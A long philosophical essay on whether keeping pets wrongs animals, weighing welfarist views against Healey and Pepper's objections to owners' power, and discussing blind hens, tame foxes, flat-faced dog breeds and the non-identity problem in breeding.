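Cochrane starts from the idea that something is in your interest if it makes your life go better for you, which is different from making you more admirable or a finer specimen of your species. Liberty can mean that nobody interferes with you, that you run your own life, or that nobody dominates you. His conclusion covers all three, so he thinks even domination need not be bad for a dog.

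Cochrane thinks people do have an interest in liberty for its own sake, and he gives two examples. In the film *The Truman Show*, Truman has a pleasant life with a loving wife and good friends, but they are all actors and his whole life is a television programme. Most of us would say that his life is not good for him, however much he enjoys it. Cochrane also imagines a woman raised as a slave who wants above all to serve her master. She gets what she wants, but it would still be better for her to be free. The example of the slave is more useful, because part of what is wrong with Truman's life is that everyone lies to him, rather than his lack of liberty.

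Cochrane argues that Truman and the slave lose something even if they have pleasure and get what they want. Both are autonomous, meaning that they can form a view of what makes a life good, revise it and try to live by it, and other people have taken those decisions away from them. This kind of autonomy requires being able to think about one's own desires and change them. Cochrane finds no evidence that cats, rats, frogs or fish can do this. He is unsure about great apes, whales and dolphins, and thinks states should ban keeping them in case they can.

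He compares breeding and training a horse for show-jumping with breeding and training a child to be a gymnast. Even gentle training obviously harms the child, because someone else has decided what her life will be. A horse has no plan of life for the trainer to override. A trainer who beats the horse or makes it attempt dangerous jumps does harm it, but the harm lies in the suffering and the danger.

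Cochrane considers two arguments that animals have an interest in liberty, neither of which assumes that they plan their lives. One comes from Tom Regan, who points out that animals have preferences and act to satisfy them, which he calls "preference autonomy". Cochrane agrees that animals have this autonomy but denies that it requires freedom. A well-treated pet dog can seek food, comfort, exercise and company while his owner keeps control of his life. By contrast, a slave cannot choose and lead her own life, even if her master is kind.

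The other way appeals to an animal's nature, as one of Chappell's readers did on behalf of cats. Cochrane replies, much as Chappell did, that natural behaviour is not always good for the animal. Stags naturally fight over mates, but a stag who loses and is badly injured is not better off for having fought. Cochrane adds that his own life would not go better if he hunted for his dinner, as humans used to do.

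A dog's interest in liberty can be just as strong when it depends on her other interests, and Cochrane thinks that dogs, cats and horses always suffer if people keep them in isolation. He wants much tougher regulation than the Animal Welfare Act provides, but he does not want to abolish pet keeping, because a sufficiently good reform would remove the harm. He kept to this view in "Born in Chains?" (2014), a chapter on domestication. Healey and Pepper quote his claim there that animals lack "an intrinsic interest in having ultimate control over their own lives".

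The obvious objection is that babies and some severely disabled people cannot plan their lives either. Cochrane accepts that they have no interest in liberty for its own sake, and says that nobody wrongs a baby by putting her in a nappy. They still have interests in avoiding suffering and in staying alive, so his view does not permit enslaving them or experimenting on them painfully. He would let an infant act in a play if it did her no harm and her parents agreed. His position is consistent, and it is less shocking than it first appears, since we already make nearly every decision for infants. But most of us think we may do so only for the infant's sake, and few people would breed children to keep an adult company, even if the children never came to object.

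Cochrane's reply to Regan is also a little too quick. Ruby can act on her desire for a walk when someone opens the door, but she cannot act on a desire to follow a scent across three fields or to mate with the dog next door. A caged hamster can act on even fewer of its desires. Cochrane can and should count each frustrated desire as a harm to the animal. How much confinement harms an animal then depends on what she wants to do and how often somebody lets her. Others, including Healey and Pepper and the National Humanities Center's *The Ethics of Captivity* (2011), hold that controlling one's own life is good in itself, even for those who can't plan it.

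### How good a pet's life must be

Martha Nussbaum and Christine Korsgaard also accept pet keeping on conditions. In *Justice for Animals* (2022), Nussbaum asks whether an animal has a real chance to do what is characteristic of its kind. A dog should be able to run, explore and spend time with others, and freedom from pain is not enough. Korsgaard defends pet keeping in *Fellow Creatures* (2018). Salkeld, who followed her arguments before he came across Francione's, took her condition to be that people give their pets the kind of life that is good for them.

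Suppose a dog spends nine hours a day alone in a flat and sleeps until her owner returns. Cochrane would have grounds for complaint only if the dog were bored, lonely or unhealthy. Even if she were none of these, Nussbaum could object that the dog has little chance to live as dogs do. Korsgaard's condition, stated so briefly, could support either view, depending on whether a good life for a dog is one she enjoys or one that suits her nature.

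Cochrane would bring up the stag again, since fighting is as natural to a stag as running is to a dog. Nussbaum can answer that not every natural behaviour is worth protecting, but she then needs a way to choose among them. One attractive way is to ask which ones the animals want and enjoy, which brings her closer to Cochrane. Each of the three conditions would rule out keeping a lonely hamster in a small cage, and all three would probably permit Ruby's life. Cats are a harder case because, as Salkeld notes, citing Korsgaard, they threaten native wildlife, so the freedom that is good for a cat may be very bad for nearby birds.

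### Better off than what?

A welfarist who says that keeping a dog doesn't harm the dog must compare the dog's life with some other life. This is easy for a pup rescued from a street in Kolkata, because we know roughly what would otherwise have happened to her. The comparison doesn't work for Ruby, because she would not exist if nobody had bred her.

Life on the street is also far too low a standard for how we treat pets. A man who chained his dog to a post for ten years could say that she had outlived nearly every street dog in West Bengal. We would not accept a similar defence from someone who adopted a child from a war zone and then neglected her, even if she was safer than before.

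Life in the wild is also a poor comparison, though Stephen Budiansky used it to argue that domestication was a fair bargain. Dogs are not wolves, and most live off people even when they have no owner, so the closest they come to a wild life is living on the street. Comparing a dog's life with never having existed sets an even lower standard, if the comparison makes sense at all. Any life slightly better than nothing would meet it, and breeders could meet it more easily still by producing animals who were content with very little.

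Healey and Pepper say the right comparison is with a world in which people do not keep pets. Nobody in that world needs to control a dog for her own good, so our need to control dogs now cannot justify keeping them. They recognise that one could say the same about children, since nobody would need to control children if people didn't have them. They answer that we assume people may have children and judge parents' power on that basis, but we are not entitled to assume that people may breed pets. This is a fair challenge to anyone who takes pet-keeping for granted. But a world without pets contains no dog who is better off than Ruby, so the comparison cannot show that her life is bad for her.

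It makes more sense to compare an existing dog's life with the other lives her family could reasonably give her. This fits Cochrane's demand for reform, and it prevents owners from excusing poor care on the grounds that the street is more dangerous. Breeding needs a separate standard, because there is no existing dog whose possible lives can be compared. A careful welfarist could say that people should breed a dog only if they can expect her life to be good, and not just better than a short life on the street or no life at all. By these standards, a family that could easily walk its dog but leaves her shut in every day wrongs her, even though she is much safer than Kolkata's street dogs.

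## A loved dog on a lead and the objection to an owner's power

Ruby's family meets any standard a reasonable welfarist would set. They walk her twice a day on a lead. Healey and Pepper still think she has a complaint, because they object to the family's power over her, however well the family uses it. They are judging the institution of pet keeping rather than individual households. Laws and customs create the positions of pet and guardian, much as they create those of citizen and police officer. Healey and Pepper ask whether animals have a complaint about being in the position of pet, even when their guardians are kind.

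### Three kinds of power in one day

At seven in the morning someone lets Ruby out to urinate. She has waited all night because the family taught her as a puppy not to do it indoors. Healey and Pepper call this educative power, which controls behaviour through training and habit. On the way to the park she stops to smell a hedge, and her owner pulls her on by the lead. That is coercive power, which works by force or threats. Owners also exercise it with harnesses, muzzles and cages.

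A sign at the park bans dogs from the children's play area. The ban is a use of normative power, the power to change what others must or may do. Nobody can exercise this power on Ruby directly, because she doesn't know that laws exist, but the state exercises it on her through people who do. In the UK, the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 makes it a crime to let a dog be dangerously out of control anywhere, even at home, and bans the ownership of certain kinds of dog. Public Spaces Protection Orders can require owners to keep their dogs off farmland.

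By evening the family has used force on Ruby perhaps twice. Otherwise they have relied on training, so a dog who walks to heel without a lead may be under as much control as one who pulls against it.

Liberal political thought starts from the idea that nobody has natural authority over anybody else. If one person gives another orders and enforces them, the second can demand a justification. Healey and Pepper treat power as legitimate only if those subject to it have no unanswered moral complaint against it. Rulers sometimes answer such complaints by pointing out that their subjects joined voluntarily, but Ruby's family cannot give this answer because she did not choose them and has no real way to leave.

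Some philosophers would say that power can be illegitimate only when it is held over those who can reason about rules. Healey and Pepper reply that nobody could then hold illegitimate power over a small child or a person with severe dementia, which is hard to believe. This is a good reply, but it shows only that the family's power over the dog needs a justification.

### Power for whose sake

Healey and Pepper's first complaint concerns what they call moral independence. Every subject of a life has its own life to lead, and others may not treat its body or its actions as tools for their projects. Nobody may force a neighbour to help paint the house, for example. The wish for a painted house does not count at all as a reason for having power over the neighbour, even if it is stronger than the neighbour's wish for a quiet afternoon.

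Healey and Pepper propose a rule, the Subject-Focused Constraint. When one party has much more power than another, only the interests of the less powerful party can justify that power. The rule also protects individuals who can't make their own decisions. We may decide when a three-year-old goes to bed, but we may not put her to work for our benefit. They cite the political philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, who think that adults have a weighty interest in raising children but that only the children's interests can justify parents' power.

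People get dogs for company, to practise looking after someone before they have a baby, or to teach their children about love and death. The constraint excludes all these reasons as grounds for a guardian's authority, which has to rest on what the dog gains. A guardian may still enjoy the dog's company, just as a teacher may enjoy teaching even though her authority has to rest on what her pupils gain.

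Ruby's family can easily give the right kind of reason. Without the lead she might run under a bus, and if nobody took charge of her meals she would go hungry. Healey and Pepper agree that she needs this control, but they think the need cannot justify the institution of pet-keeping. Under their Source Constraint, power that is necessary to solve a problem for its subjects is still not legitimate if the would-be ruler is to blame for the problem.

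### Anna and the pond

A case adapted from the philosopher Daniel Viehoff illustrates the Source Constraint. Anna pushes a child into a pond because she craves the feeling of giving orders. Three bystanders, Billy, Charlie and Den, can save the child only through a complicated joint effort, and only Anna knows the area well enough to direct it. The bystanders must do as she says, because the child's life depends on it. But they can still complain about her power over them, because she created the emergency to get it.

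Anna does have a duty to direct the rescue, and Healey and Pepper call this a "local" justification. Ruby's family likewise has a duty to hold her lead beside a busy road. But Ruby needs restraining there only because people brought her to live among cars, so the danger cannot justify a practice that keeps putting dogs in her position.

Anna did the pushing herself, but nobody alive today domesticated the wolf, and most owners have never bred a dog. Healey and Pepper answer with the example of men born in Britain or the United States in the early nineteenth century, who had not set up the institutions that gave them power over women but could choose whether to uphold them. People today likewise inherited pet keeping and are responsible for whether it continues. Breeders, owners, lawmakers and citizens without pets have different shares of this responsibility. This seems right, because a family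 that buys a puppy gives the breeder a reason to produce another.

But breeding a dog differs somewhat from both examples, because it raises the non-identity problem again. The child was safe on the bank before Anna came along, and the women of 1810 were already alive and would have gained from reform. Ruby's breeder did not take her from an earlier, safer life, and a puppy gains nothing from a decision not to breed it.

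The word "culpably" causes a further difficulty. We know that Anna is to blame before we ask anything about her power, because pushing children into ponds is wrong. Whether breeding puppies is wrong is in dispute, so the Source Constraint can't settle it. Healey and Pepper might say that breeders are culpable because, like Anna, they create the need for their own purposes. But people who have a baby because they want one also create needs for their own purposes, and we don't usually blame them. Healey and Pepper therefore have to show that a pet's position is bad for the animal, which their other two complaints are meant to do.

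### Control over one's own body

Cochrane thinks that only those who can form and revise a plan of life have an interest in liberty for its own sake. Healey and Pepper think this misses what the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, in an essay on permanent dementia, calls "the basic value of being in control of one's experience", which matters even to people who can plan. Shiffrin argues that because each of us has to live through our own experiences alone, it is fitting that we choose them.

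One of her examples is an adult who wants a third chocolate bar or another beer. Nobody else may take it away, even if he knows it is bad for him, and even though it has nothing to do with his deeper values. Rights over our bodies are similar. A stranger who strokes your hair on a train doesn't upset your life plans, but you have a strong objection to an experience you did not want.

Healey and Pepper conclude that control over one's body and surroundings is good in itself as well as useful, and that it is part of what makes life go well for any individual who acts on its own desires. Most pets do act on their own desires. *The unjust power dynamics of pet ownership*, by Pepper and Healey, mentions gerbils building burrows, rabbits grooming one another and dogs looking for their favourite treats. A hamster in a plastic cage has very little control. Ruby has more, but other people still decide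 when she has a bath, which dogs she meets and whether she ever mates. They could also take her to a shelter tomorrow or have her put down.

Many of the published objections to this argument are older than the paper. The page for the Ethics Untangled podcast episode *Should we stop keeping pets?*, with Pepper and Healey, lists two works by Cochrane as opposing views, along with a 2022 chapter by Clare Palmer and T. J. Kasperbauer. The Prindle Institute's *Pet Ownership and the Ethical Perils of Domination* raises another objection. It treats an interest in autonomy as a desire to be able to satisfy one's other desires without outside control. The writer's dog wants to go outside, snuggle on the couch and chase squirrels, but probably has no further desire to do these things without constraint.

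That may be true of the dog, but Shiffrin's chocolate eater need not have any such wish either. A toddler who screams while her father forces her arms into a coat has no opinion about constraint in general, and the coat is good for her, but being held down still seems bad for her. Healey and Pepper are probably right that dogs have this kind of interest in not being constrained.

The weight of the interest is harder to judge. An adult has a right to a third chocolate bar, but a toddler doesn't, and we would take it from a dog because chocolate is poisonous to dogs. Parents override a small child's wishes many times a day, with good reason.

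Pepper thinks people intervene too readily. In reply to a reader of her Justice Everywhere post, she says that many animals are competent to make decisions, and that it may sometimes be right to let them be even if they suffer as a result. Healey points out that we often leave other people alone when they are obviously about to harm themselves. Letting an animal be is plausible for a street dog in Kolkata who knows her roads, but less so for Ruby beside a motorway.

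Since Healey and Pepper count control as part of wellbeing, a welfarist can add it to the list of things a dog needs, along with exercise and company. Ruby's life may well then be better than a freer one on the street. Healey and Pepper would object that she needs so much protection only because people put her in this position. But that objection returns to the Source Constraint and the question of whether putting her there was wrong.

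### Dependence that people could have avoided

The remaining complaint is about risk. If Anna has power over Billy, she may harm him because she doesn't know what is good for him, doesn't care enough to find out, or wants to use him for something. Constitutions divide power between branches of government for similar reasons. Pets depend on people who can fail them in all of these ways, and pets have no say in the laws meant to protect them.

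Rabbits are active, social animals, but Pepper's Justice Everywhere post cites PDSA figures from 2022 in which 46% of the UK's roughly one million pet rabbits lived without another rabbit. About a fifth of owners said they typically went 24 hours at a time without interacting with their rabbits. Few of these owners can have meant harm. They probably did not know what a rabbit needs, or had stopped thinking about it.

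Healey and Pepper do not think dependence is bad in itself. They follow the political philosopher Robert Goodin, who objects to dependence when it exposes people to abuse and when society could have arranged things differently. Homelessness makes people vulnerable in this way, and so did the old marriage laws. According to Goodin, a relationship is especially dangerous when it has these four marks:

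1. One party has much more power than the other.
2. The weaker party needs what the relationship provides in order to protect its vital interests.
3. The weaker party cannot get it anywhere else.
4. The stronger party can decide whether to provide it.

Ruby's relationship with her family has all four, although the Animal Welfare Act puts some limits on the family's discretion. A street dog who begs from a dozen households may be hungrier, but no single person can starve her by losing interest.

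Ruby runs little risk, because her family is devoted to her. Healey and Pepper can reply that they are judging the institution, and that nobody can know in advance whether a puppy will get a family like hers. A practice that gives almost anyone this much power over an animal will give many animals bad owners. This is probably their most persuasive complaint, since it doesn't require us to decide how much a dog values control for its own sake. But it is also the easiest to reduce by reform, because a society could weaken the third and fourth marks without getting rid of dogs.

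### Whether the argument condemns having children

Parents also control where their children sleep, what they eat and whom they meet. Children cannot leave, and their parents created their dependence by having them. If the argument against pet keeping is sound, parenthood might seem wrong for the same reasons.

Healey and Pepper first point out that parents' power can be illegitimate, so we can't assume that whatever is acceptable for children is acceptable for pets. They then give two answers. One is that whatever permits people to have children does not obviously permit them to breed pets. People have rights over their own bodies and reproduction, but pets are not products of human reproduction, as Healey tells a reader of his blog post.

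This is a real difference. A government that stopped people having children would have to control their bodies, whereas a ban on commercial dog breeding would only close some businesses. But the right to have children rests largely on the interests of the people who want them, and the Subject-Focused Constraint was supposed to keep rulers' interests out of the justification for their power. Healey and Pepper could reply that the parents' interests justify having the child, while the child's interests justify the power. But a dog breeder could likewise say that people's wish for company justifies breeding the puppies, while the puppies' needs justify the lead. To answer the breeder, Healey and Pepper need to show that a wish for company is not a good enough reason to create a dependent animal, and their constraints on power don't show this.

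Brighouse and Swift's other answer is that good parents prepare their children to live without them, which makes raising a child "very different from having a pet". Pepper adds that owners often do the opposite, giving dogs and caged animals few chances to learn to do things for themselves.

Some children, however, will never be able to live independently. Suppose a couple decide to have a child knowing that she will have a severe cognitive disability. They, or someone else, will make most of her important decisions for as long as she lives. Many people would not think this power wrongs her, provided her parents use it for her good and help her do what she can for herself. If they are right, power can be permanent without being illegitimate. Healey and Pepper could answer that the parents wanted a child and accepted her dependence, whereas breeders have selected dogs for dependence. That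 is a fair criticism of people who breed for docility, but it hardly applies to dogs born from unplanned matings.

### Why some power over children may be both justified and regrettable

Healey and Pepper also cite the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who believes that adults should make children no more dependent than they have to be. In *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination*, Gheaus (2020) asks how someone who objects to domination, even when nobody misuses it, should view parents' power. Small children cannot control adults' power, so she uses a different test for them, on which parents dominate a child if they can act against the child's interests with impunity.

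Ordinary parents fail this test. In many places they can refuse a vaccination that would benefit their child, or dismiss a nanny the child loves and stop her from visiting. The law could take away some of these powers. But parents who share their lives with a child make many quick decisions and will sometimes choose the outing they prefer themselves. If officials monitored every decision, or parents constantly censored themselves, parent and child would lose their closeness. Children have a strong interest in that closeness, so they also have an interest in being raised by people with some dominating power over them, though not in having that power used against them. Gheaus thinks this power is justified but still regrettable.

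In *Children's Vulnerability and Legitimate Authority Over Children*, Gheaus finds that three of Goodin's four marks cannot or should not disappear from child-rearing, because children need care, adults must be stronger than children to give it, and they need some discretion in how they do so. The fourth is that parents are the only people a child can turn to, and Gheaus thinks this can change. She would share their role more widely by taking away their right to exclude other caring adults and requiring all children over the age of one to attend good day care. In the 2020 paper she also proposes a secular form of godparenting, so that every child has lasting relationships with adults outside the home and somebody to go to when care at home fails.

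Much of this applies to Ruby. She sleeps on the children's beds and goes on holiday with the family, and they could not live with her like that if they needed permission for every decision. Some of their discretion is therefore good for her, and the fact that it dominates her doesn't show that they should give it up. She would also benefit from knowing a neighbour who had keys to the house, a right to walk her and the standing to complain if the family began to neglect her.

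Gheaus's argument doesn't settle whether we should breed more dogs, though. She assumes that children exist and that someone must raise them. Healey and Pepper can accept everything she says about the best way to treat individuals who depend on us and still deny that we should breed more dogs.

### Dogs from the shelter and the street

Several readers of Healey's post asked whether rescued animals are different, and he largely agrees that they are. He does not want people to turn all their pets loose, and he thinks people should give a home to an animal that will be much worse off without one. He compares this with rescuing people from a natural disaster or a war, after which we try to stop others from ending up in the same danger. One reader pointed out that a street dog is also subject to human power, since she lives at the mercy of a public that includes people willing to poison her or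 run her over. Moving in with one careful person may therefore reduce the power that threatens her.

Pepper similarly thinks it would be a further injustice to force animals out of good homes when many would prefer to stay. She recognises that people have shaped these preferences but does not think this makes the preferences irrelevant.

Adopting a rescue dog fits the two constraints fairly well. A woman who adopts an abandoned greyhound didn't cause his need for a home, and that need is the right kind of reason for her to have power over him. She may have gone to the shelter partly because she was lonely, but the Subject-Focused Constraint applies to what justifies her power, not to her motives for taking it on. If she had paid a breeder for a puppy, she would have helped create the need that she then met.

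The street dogs of Kolkata are a more difficult case. They have pups without breeders, so people could keep adopting them for centuries. Healey says that the case for rescue cannot justify deliberately maintaining pet keeping, but nobody has to maintain this supply of dogs. To end it, the city would have to sterilise dogs who belong to no one, which conflicts with the interest in controlling their own bodies that Healey and Pepper attribute to them. Pepper's published view on reproduction is about pets. She says guardians must stop their animals from breeding if the young could survive only by living with humans. Pups in Kolkata can survive outside a household, though most don't live long.

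### Whether people could keep dogs for the dogs' sake

Healey and Pepper doubt that any reform could make pet keeping legitimate. Most proposals protect the animals' welfare but leave the power with the owner. The Prindle Institute article, for example, proposes a "bill of rights" that would entitle every pet to adequate food, shelter and water, medical care, physical and mental stimulation and, where appropriate, companionship. A government agency would enforce it. This would prevent much misery and limit owners' discretion, but an owner who met the standards would still control the animal's life.

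More ambitious proposals would change the relationship itself. Allen and von Essen, in *Neo-Republicanism as a Route to Animal Non-Domination*, want to liberate animals from human domination without separating them from humans. Healey and Pepper don't want complete separation either. They object only to relationships in which a social institution gives people extensive, one-sided power over individual animals.

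Suppose, then, that nobody may buy or sell a dog. Ruby knows three households on her street and can walk safely between them, and if she stops going home, she moves to one of the others. Her guardians teach her only what she needs to keep herself and others safe. They can't have her killed unless she is suffering and cannot recover, and an independent advocate can end their guardianship if it is no longer good for her. The cat at the Malaysian guesthouse already lives a little like this.

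People would still have power over Ruby, but less of it, and they could justify the power they kept by appealing to her interests. No household would have a monopoly on her care. For dogs already alive, an arrangement like this would largely meet all three complaints. Healey and Pepper could even recommend it, since they think we must give existing pets the best lives we can.

Creating the next generation is harder to justify on their terms, because puppies who don't yet exist have no interests that could count in favour of creating them. If people let the dogs on Ruby's street have puppies, they will probably do so because they like living with dogs, and under the constraint that wish cannot justify having power over them. Yet the constraint doesn't clearly forbid acting on the wish, provided the power people then have over each puppy is for the puppy's sake. Whether they would be culpable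 for the puppies' dependence is the question the case of Anna left open, and it is much harder to blame them in this society than in one that sells hamsters in plastic spaceships.

Few people may want dogs on these terms. Healey and Pepper point out that people like to choose their pets, to be loved and obeyed by them, and to have them fit in with the household. In Justice Everywhere's *The Heart Wants What It Wants (But That Doesn’t Make It Right)*, Pepper argues that progress depends on people looking honestly at why they want pets. She and Healey suspect that any reform deep enough to make owners' power legitimate would essentially end pet keeping as people know it. They may be right, because a family that could lose Ruby to the neighbours if she preferred their garden would not have a pet in the usual sense.

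## Blind hens, tame foxes and animals bred to be content

For thousands of years, people have bred from the dogs who liked people. If Ruby could move in with the neighbours but chose to stay, her family would take it as a sign that she was happy with them, but her choice may show only that the breeding worked. Francione expresses the same suspicion when he remarks that breeders made dogs servile. Blind chickens are a useful test of this suspicion because they seem to suit their conditions yet obviously lack something.

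### Hens that cannot see one another

Hens in large flocks often pull out one another's feathers, and some turn to cannibalism. Ali (1983), in *The effect of ’rc’ mutation on the performance of chickens*, compared ordinary hens with hens from a strain blind from birth. Over two months the blind hens laid 12.7% more eggs on less feed, kept more of their feathers and coped better with crowding. Ali took this as circumstantial evidence that the blind hens were under less stress. He and K. M. Cheng published the results in 1985 and thought the strain's potential for egg production in cages was worth exploring.

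But egg numbers are a poor guide to how a hen feels. The Poultry Site's *Researcher Delves Into Why Naturally Blind Chickens Perform Better* (2007) describes another blind strain that starts laying early because the birds have no retina, so blue-green light doesn't inhibit their laying. Such a hen could lay more eggs without being any happier.

Calm behaviour can mislead us too. For *The Effect of Lack of Visual Input on the Development of Fear* (2026), researchers laid chickens from Ali's strain on their backs, held them for 15 seconds and timed how long they lay still after release. Frightened chickens usually lie still for longer. The blind birds generally got up sooner, but their mutation also disrupts a chemical messenger in the brain that may be needed for freezing. A blind hen might therefore be afraid without freezing.

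Later studies found clearer signs of trouble. *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry* (Collins, Forkman and colleagues, 2011) compared 20 blind chicks from a different strain with 20 sighted ones. The blind chicks kept further apart and pecked less at their surroundings. They also walked in circles, pecked at the air and bumped into things, and at six weeks they weighed 7.4% less. *The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) describes a follow-up in which nearly 30% of the blind birds died, compared with 4% of the sighted ones.

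Sandøe and colleagues suspect that Ali's blind hens only seemed to do well because his sighted hens were doing unusually badly, with so much pecking. The later studies used strains with other mutations, and much of their evidence comes from chicks, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, blindness now seems unlikely to be good for hens, except perhaps in sheds so bad that sight mainly helps them to hurt one another.

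### The blind chicken problem

The philosophical question remains, because we can imagine blind hens that do suffer less. Thompson (2008), in *The Opposite of Human Enhancement*, discusses "disenhancement", or producing animals with fewer abilities so that they suffer less. Most people find breeding blind hens repellent, but if welfare is all that matters and the sheds won't change, it looks like an improvement. Thompson found good arguments for disenhancement in the main theories of animal ethics, and found that the arguments against it were mostly fallacious or question-begging.

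Someone who cares only about welfare can make a limited objection to blind hens. Sandøe and colleagues point out that blind hens could be better than what we have now and still be the wrong choice, if using them stopped farmers from developing better housing. *Making sense of animal disenhancement* likewise bases its objection on the institutions that would use the technology. But if better housing will never come, Sandøe and colleagues see no reason in principle to object.

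The philosopher Bernard Rollin reached a similar conclusion from a seemingly opposite starting point. He thought that people owe animals more than freedom from pain, because each animal has a *telos*, a nature that gives it particular needs. In *Cultural variation, animal welfare and telos* (Rollin 2007), he expected meeting these needs to become a worldwide ideal, as human rights have. A hen with a strong urge to nest, for example, needs somewhere to nest. But Rollin saw nothing wrong with changing the urge instead, if that made hens happier and harmed nobody else. "Telos is not sacred", he wrote, and what matters is the interests that follow from it. His principle of welfare conservation requires that the altered animals be no worse off than unaltered ones would have been.

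This is a sensible rule for removing a disease, but it is less attractive when a breeder removes a desire. A hen with no urge to nest doesn't miss a nest, but she also never enjoys making one. If the cage stays bare, she is no worse off than a frustrated hen, so the rule allows the change. For the same reason, it would then allow the breeder to remove the urges to scratch, to bathe in dust and to join other hens. The rule always compares her with an ordinary hen in the same bad cage, so it never counts the better life that a better cage would have allowed. Milligan (2022), in *Animal Telos and Preference Adaptation*, also thinks that Rollin's approach leaves out some important harms, though he accepts that a pragmatic concern for welfare might lead to it. Hadley adds that an animal with reduced abilities will still have some preferences unless it is completely unconscious, and these can give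 it moral claims on us.

### Dignity and character

Other philosophers object even where welfare improves. Some appeal to an animal's integrity, roughly its wholeness as a member of its kind. In *Beyond Welfare*, Ortiz rejects that argument but defends one based on dignity. She thinks we have a reason not to engineer animals that cannot develop the functions normal for their species, though other reasons can outweigh it.

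It is hard to see whom the reason protects. A cat loses something when a vet neuters it, but a hen who was blind from conception has not lost her sight. Sandøe and colleagues ask why a change should matter morally if it makes no difference to any animal or person. What is normal also depends on which animals we compare. Most dogs would do badly as wolves, and nobody thinks this demeans them. If farmers kept blind hens for a thousand years, blindness would be normal for those hens.

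Thompson tentatively suggested that the fault lies in the people who would make hens blind to suit a shed, since doing so seems arrogant and cold. A teaching case from the Online Ethics Center recounts his comparison between a small factory owner and the market leaders who set the terms of competition. Conditions in their factories are equally bad, but the leaders seem worse because they could change the terms. Clare Palmer doubts that appealing to people's character helps, because someone could breed blind hens humbly and out of compassion. She adds that it isn't clear why gene technology should be more arrogant than ordinary selective breeding.

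Palmer is right about a person who can't change the sheds. But most of the discomfort comes from imagining an industry that could change the sheds and alters the hens instead because that is cheaper. The same objection applies to pets. If a firm bred a dog that slept contentedly through nine hours alone in a flat, the dog might have nothing to complain about, but we could still criticise owners who bought it to avoid hiring a dog walker.

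### Foxes bred to like people

Nobody today can observe how Ruby's ancestors became tame, but Soviet geneticists tried to repeat the process with foxes. Dmitri Belyaev began the experiment in 1959 with silver foxes from fur farms, and Lyudmila Trut ran it with him in Siberia. As Trut (1999) recounts in *Early Canid Domestication*, the researchers tested each cub by offering it food and trying to stroke it. They bred only from the tamest, usually no more than one male in twenty and one female in five. They did not train the foxes and limited the cubs' contact with people, so that any tameness would come from breeding.

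By the sixth generation, some cubs whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like puppies. Trut called these foxes the "domesticated elite". They made up 18% of the tenth generation, 35% of the twentieth, and 70–80% of the foxes by the late 1990s, after 30 to 35 generations. Stress hormone levels also fell. From about the eighth generation, some foxes had white patches, floppy ears or curly tails.

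Many biologists took these changes in appearance as evidence for a "domestication syndrome", a set of traits that supposedly comes with tameness in all domesticated mammals. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) dispute this in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. They traced Belyaev's foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had been breeding foxes since the late nineteenth century and some of the foxes already had white spots, so the experiment had not started with wild animals. They also found that researchers disagreed about which traits belonged to the syndrome, and that few domesticated species clearly had all of them. The archaeologist Melinda Zeder (2020) defended the idea in a reply, *Straw Foxes*.

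This dispute is mostly about the foxes' ears and coats. Lord and colleagues do not deny that selection made the foxes friendlier, which is the result that matters for Ruby. Trut also moved embryos between tame mothers and mothers from a line bred for aggression. The cubs mostly behaved like their genetic mothers, so the tame foxes had not simply learned to put up with people.

A fox who isn't terrified of her keepers surely has an easier life on a farm than one who is, so Rollin's rule would allow breeding foxes to be tame. But the tame foxes still lived in cages, and a fox who craves company but gets only a few minutes of it a day may be lonely, even if she is no longer afraid. Breeding an animal to love people gives it a new need for their company, which somebody then has to meet.

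### Friendly dogs who cannot breathe

Pugs, French bulldogs and bulldogs are popular partly because they are affectionate and easy to live with. Breeders have shortened their skulls without shortening the soft tissue inside to match, so many have narrow nostrils and too much tissue in the throat. The resulting disease, brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome, makes dogs snort, overheat, struggle for breath and, in severe cases, collapse. *Health of Pug dogs in the UK* (O'Neill et al., 2022) found that the odds of this diagnosis were about 54 times higher in pugs than in other dogs.

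Owners often don't recognise breathing disease in their dogs. In *Do dog owners perceive the clinical signs related to conformational inherited disorders as 'normal' for the breed?* (2012), Packer and colleagues asked people at a veterinary hospital about their dogs' breathing. Among owners whose dogs had the disease, 58% said their dog had no breathing problem, though many of them also reported frequent, severe signs of one. They seem to have thought snoring and snorting were normal for such dogs.

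Packer and other colleagues later surveyed 2,168 owners of these three breeds in *Great expectations, inconvenient truths* (2019) and found that 36.5% of the dogs had trouble with heat and 17.9% with breathing. Yet 70.9% of owners rated their dog's health as very good or the best possible, and only 6.8% thought their dog was less healthy than average for its breed.

These people love their dogs and see them every day. A pug who greets them with a wagging tail is pleased to see them, but he may also be short of air. He has never breathed freely, so he can't miss it as a dog who suddenly fell ill would. Under Rollin's rule, this sort of breeding is wrong because the dogs are worse off than longer-nosed ones would be in the same homes. Blindness was at least supposed to benefit the hen, but the pug's flat face only makes him more appealing to buyers.

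### A breeder and two litters

It is surprisingly hard to show that breeding a flat-faced dog wrongs him. Suppose a breeder can mate her French bulldog with a flat-faced champion or with a healthy dog with a longer nose. The champion's puppies will sell for more. They will struggle to breathe but have lives worth living, say four out of ten. The other dog's puppies will breathe easily and have lives that rate eight. She chooses the champion, and one of the puppies is Otto.

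Most of us think she chose wrongly, and Otto looks like the victim. But if she had chosen the other father, different sperm would have met the eggs and Otto would never have existed. Nobody could have given him the life worth eight, because it would have belonged to another puppy. This is the non-identity problem. Karri Heikkinen, writing in the Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy (2025), presents it as a conflict between claims that all seem true. In Otto's case they are:

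1. An act is wrong only if it makes someone worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. Being brought into existence with a life worth living does not make anyone worse off than never existing.
3. The breeder acted wrongly.

We have to give up at least one of these. We could drop the first and say that the breeder made the world worse, even though she made no particular dog worse off. But if better lives make the world better, we also seem to have a reason to breed as many happy dogs as we can, which is the conclusion the procreation asymmetry was meant to avoid. We could instead change what we mean by harm, so that causing a dog to choke harms him even if he could not have existed without choking. This fits Otto's case well, but every puppy will suffer something, so we would need to explain why breeding a healthy one doesn't harm it too.

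Another option is a conditional duty, under which nobody has to breed dogs, but anyone who does should breed those who can be expected to live best. This also requires giving up the first claim, since a breeder can break the duty without making any dog worse off. It seems to me the most plausible rule for breeders, because it gives the right answer about the two litters without requiring anyone to produce more puppies. Some philosophers, including David Boonin, drop the third claim instead and conclude that such a breeder does nothing wrong. Heikkinen objects that this would also excuse us for leaving future generations a ruined climate, as long as their lives were still worth living.

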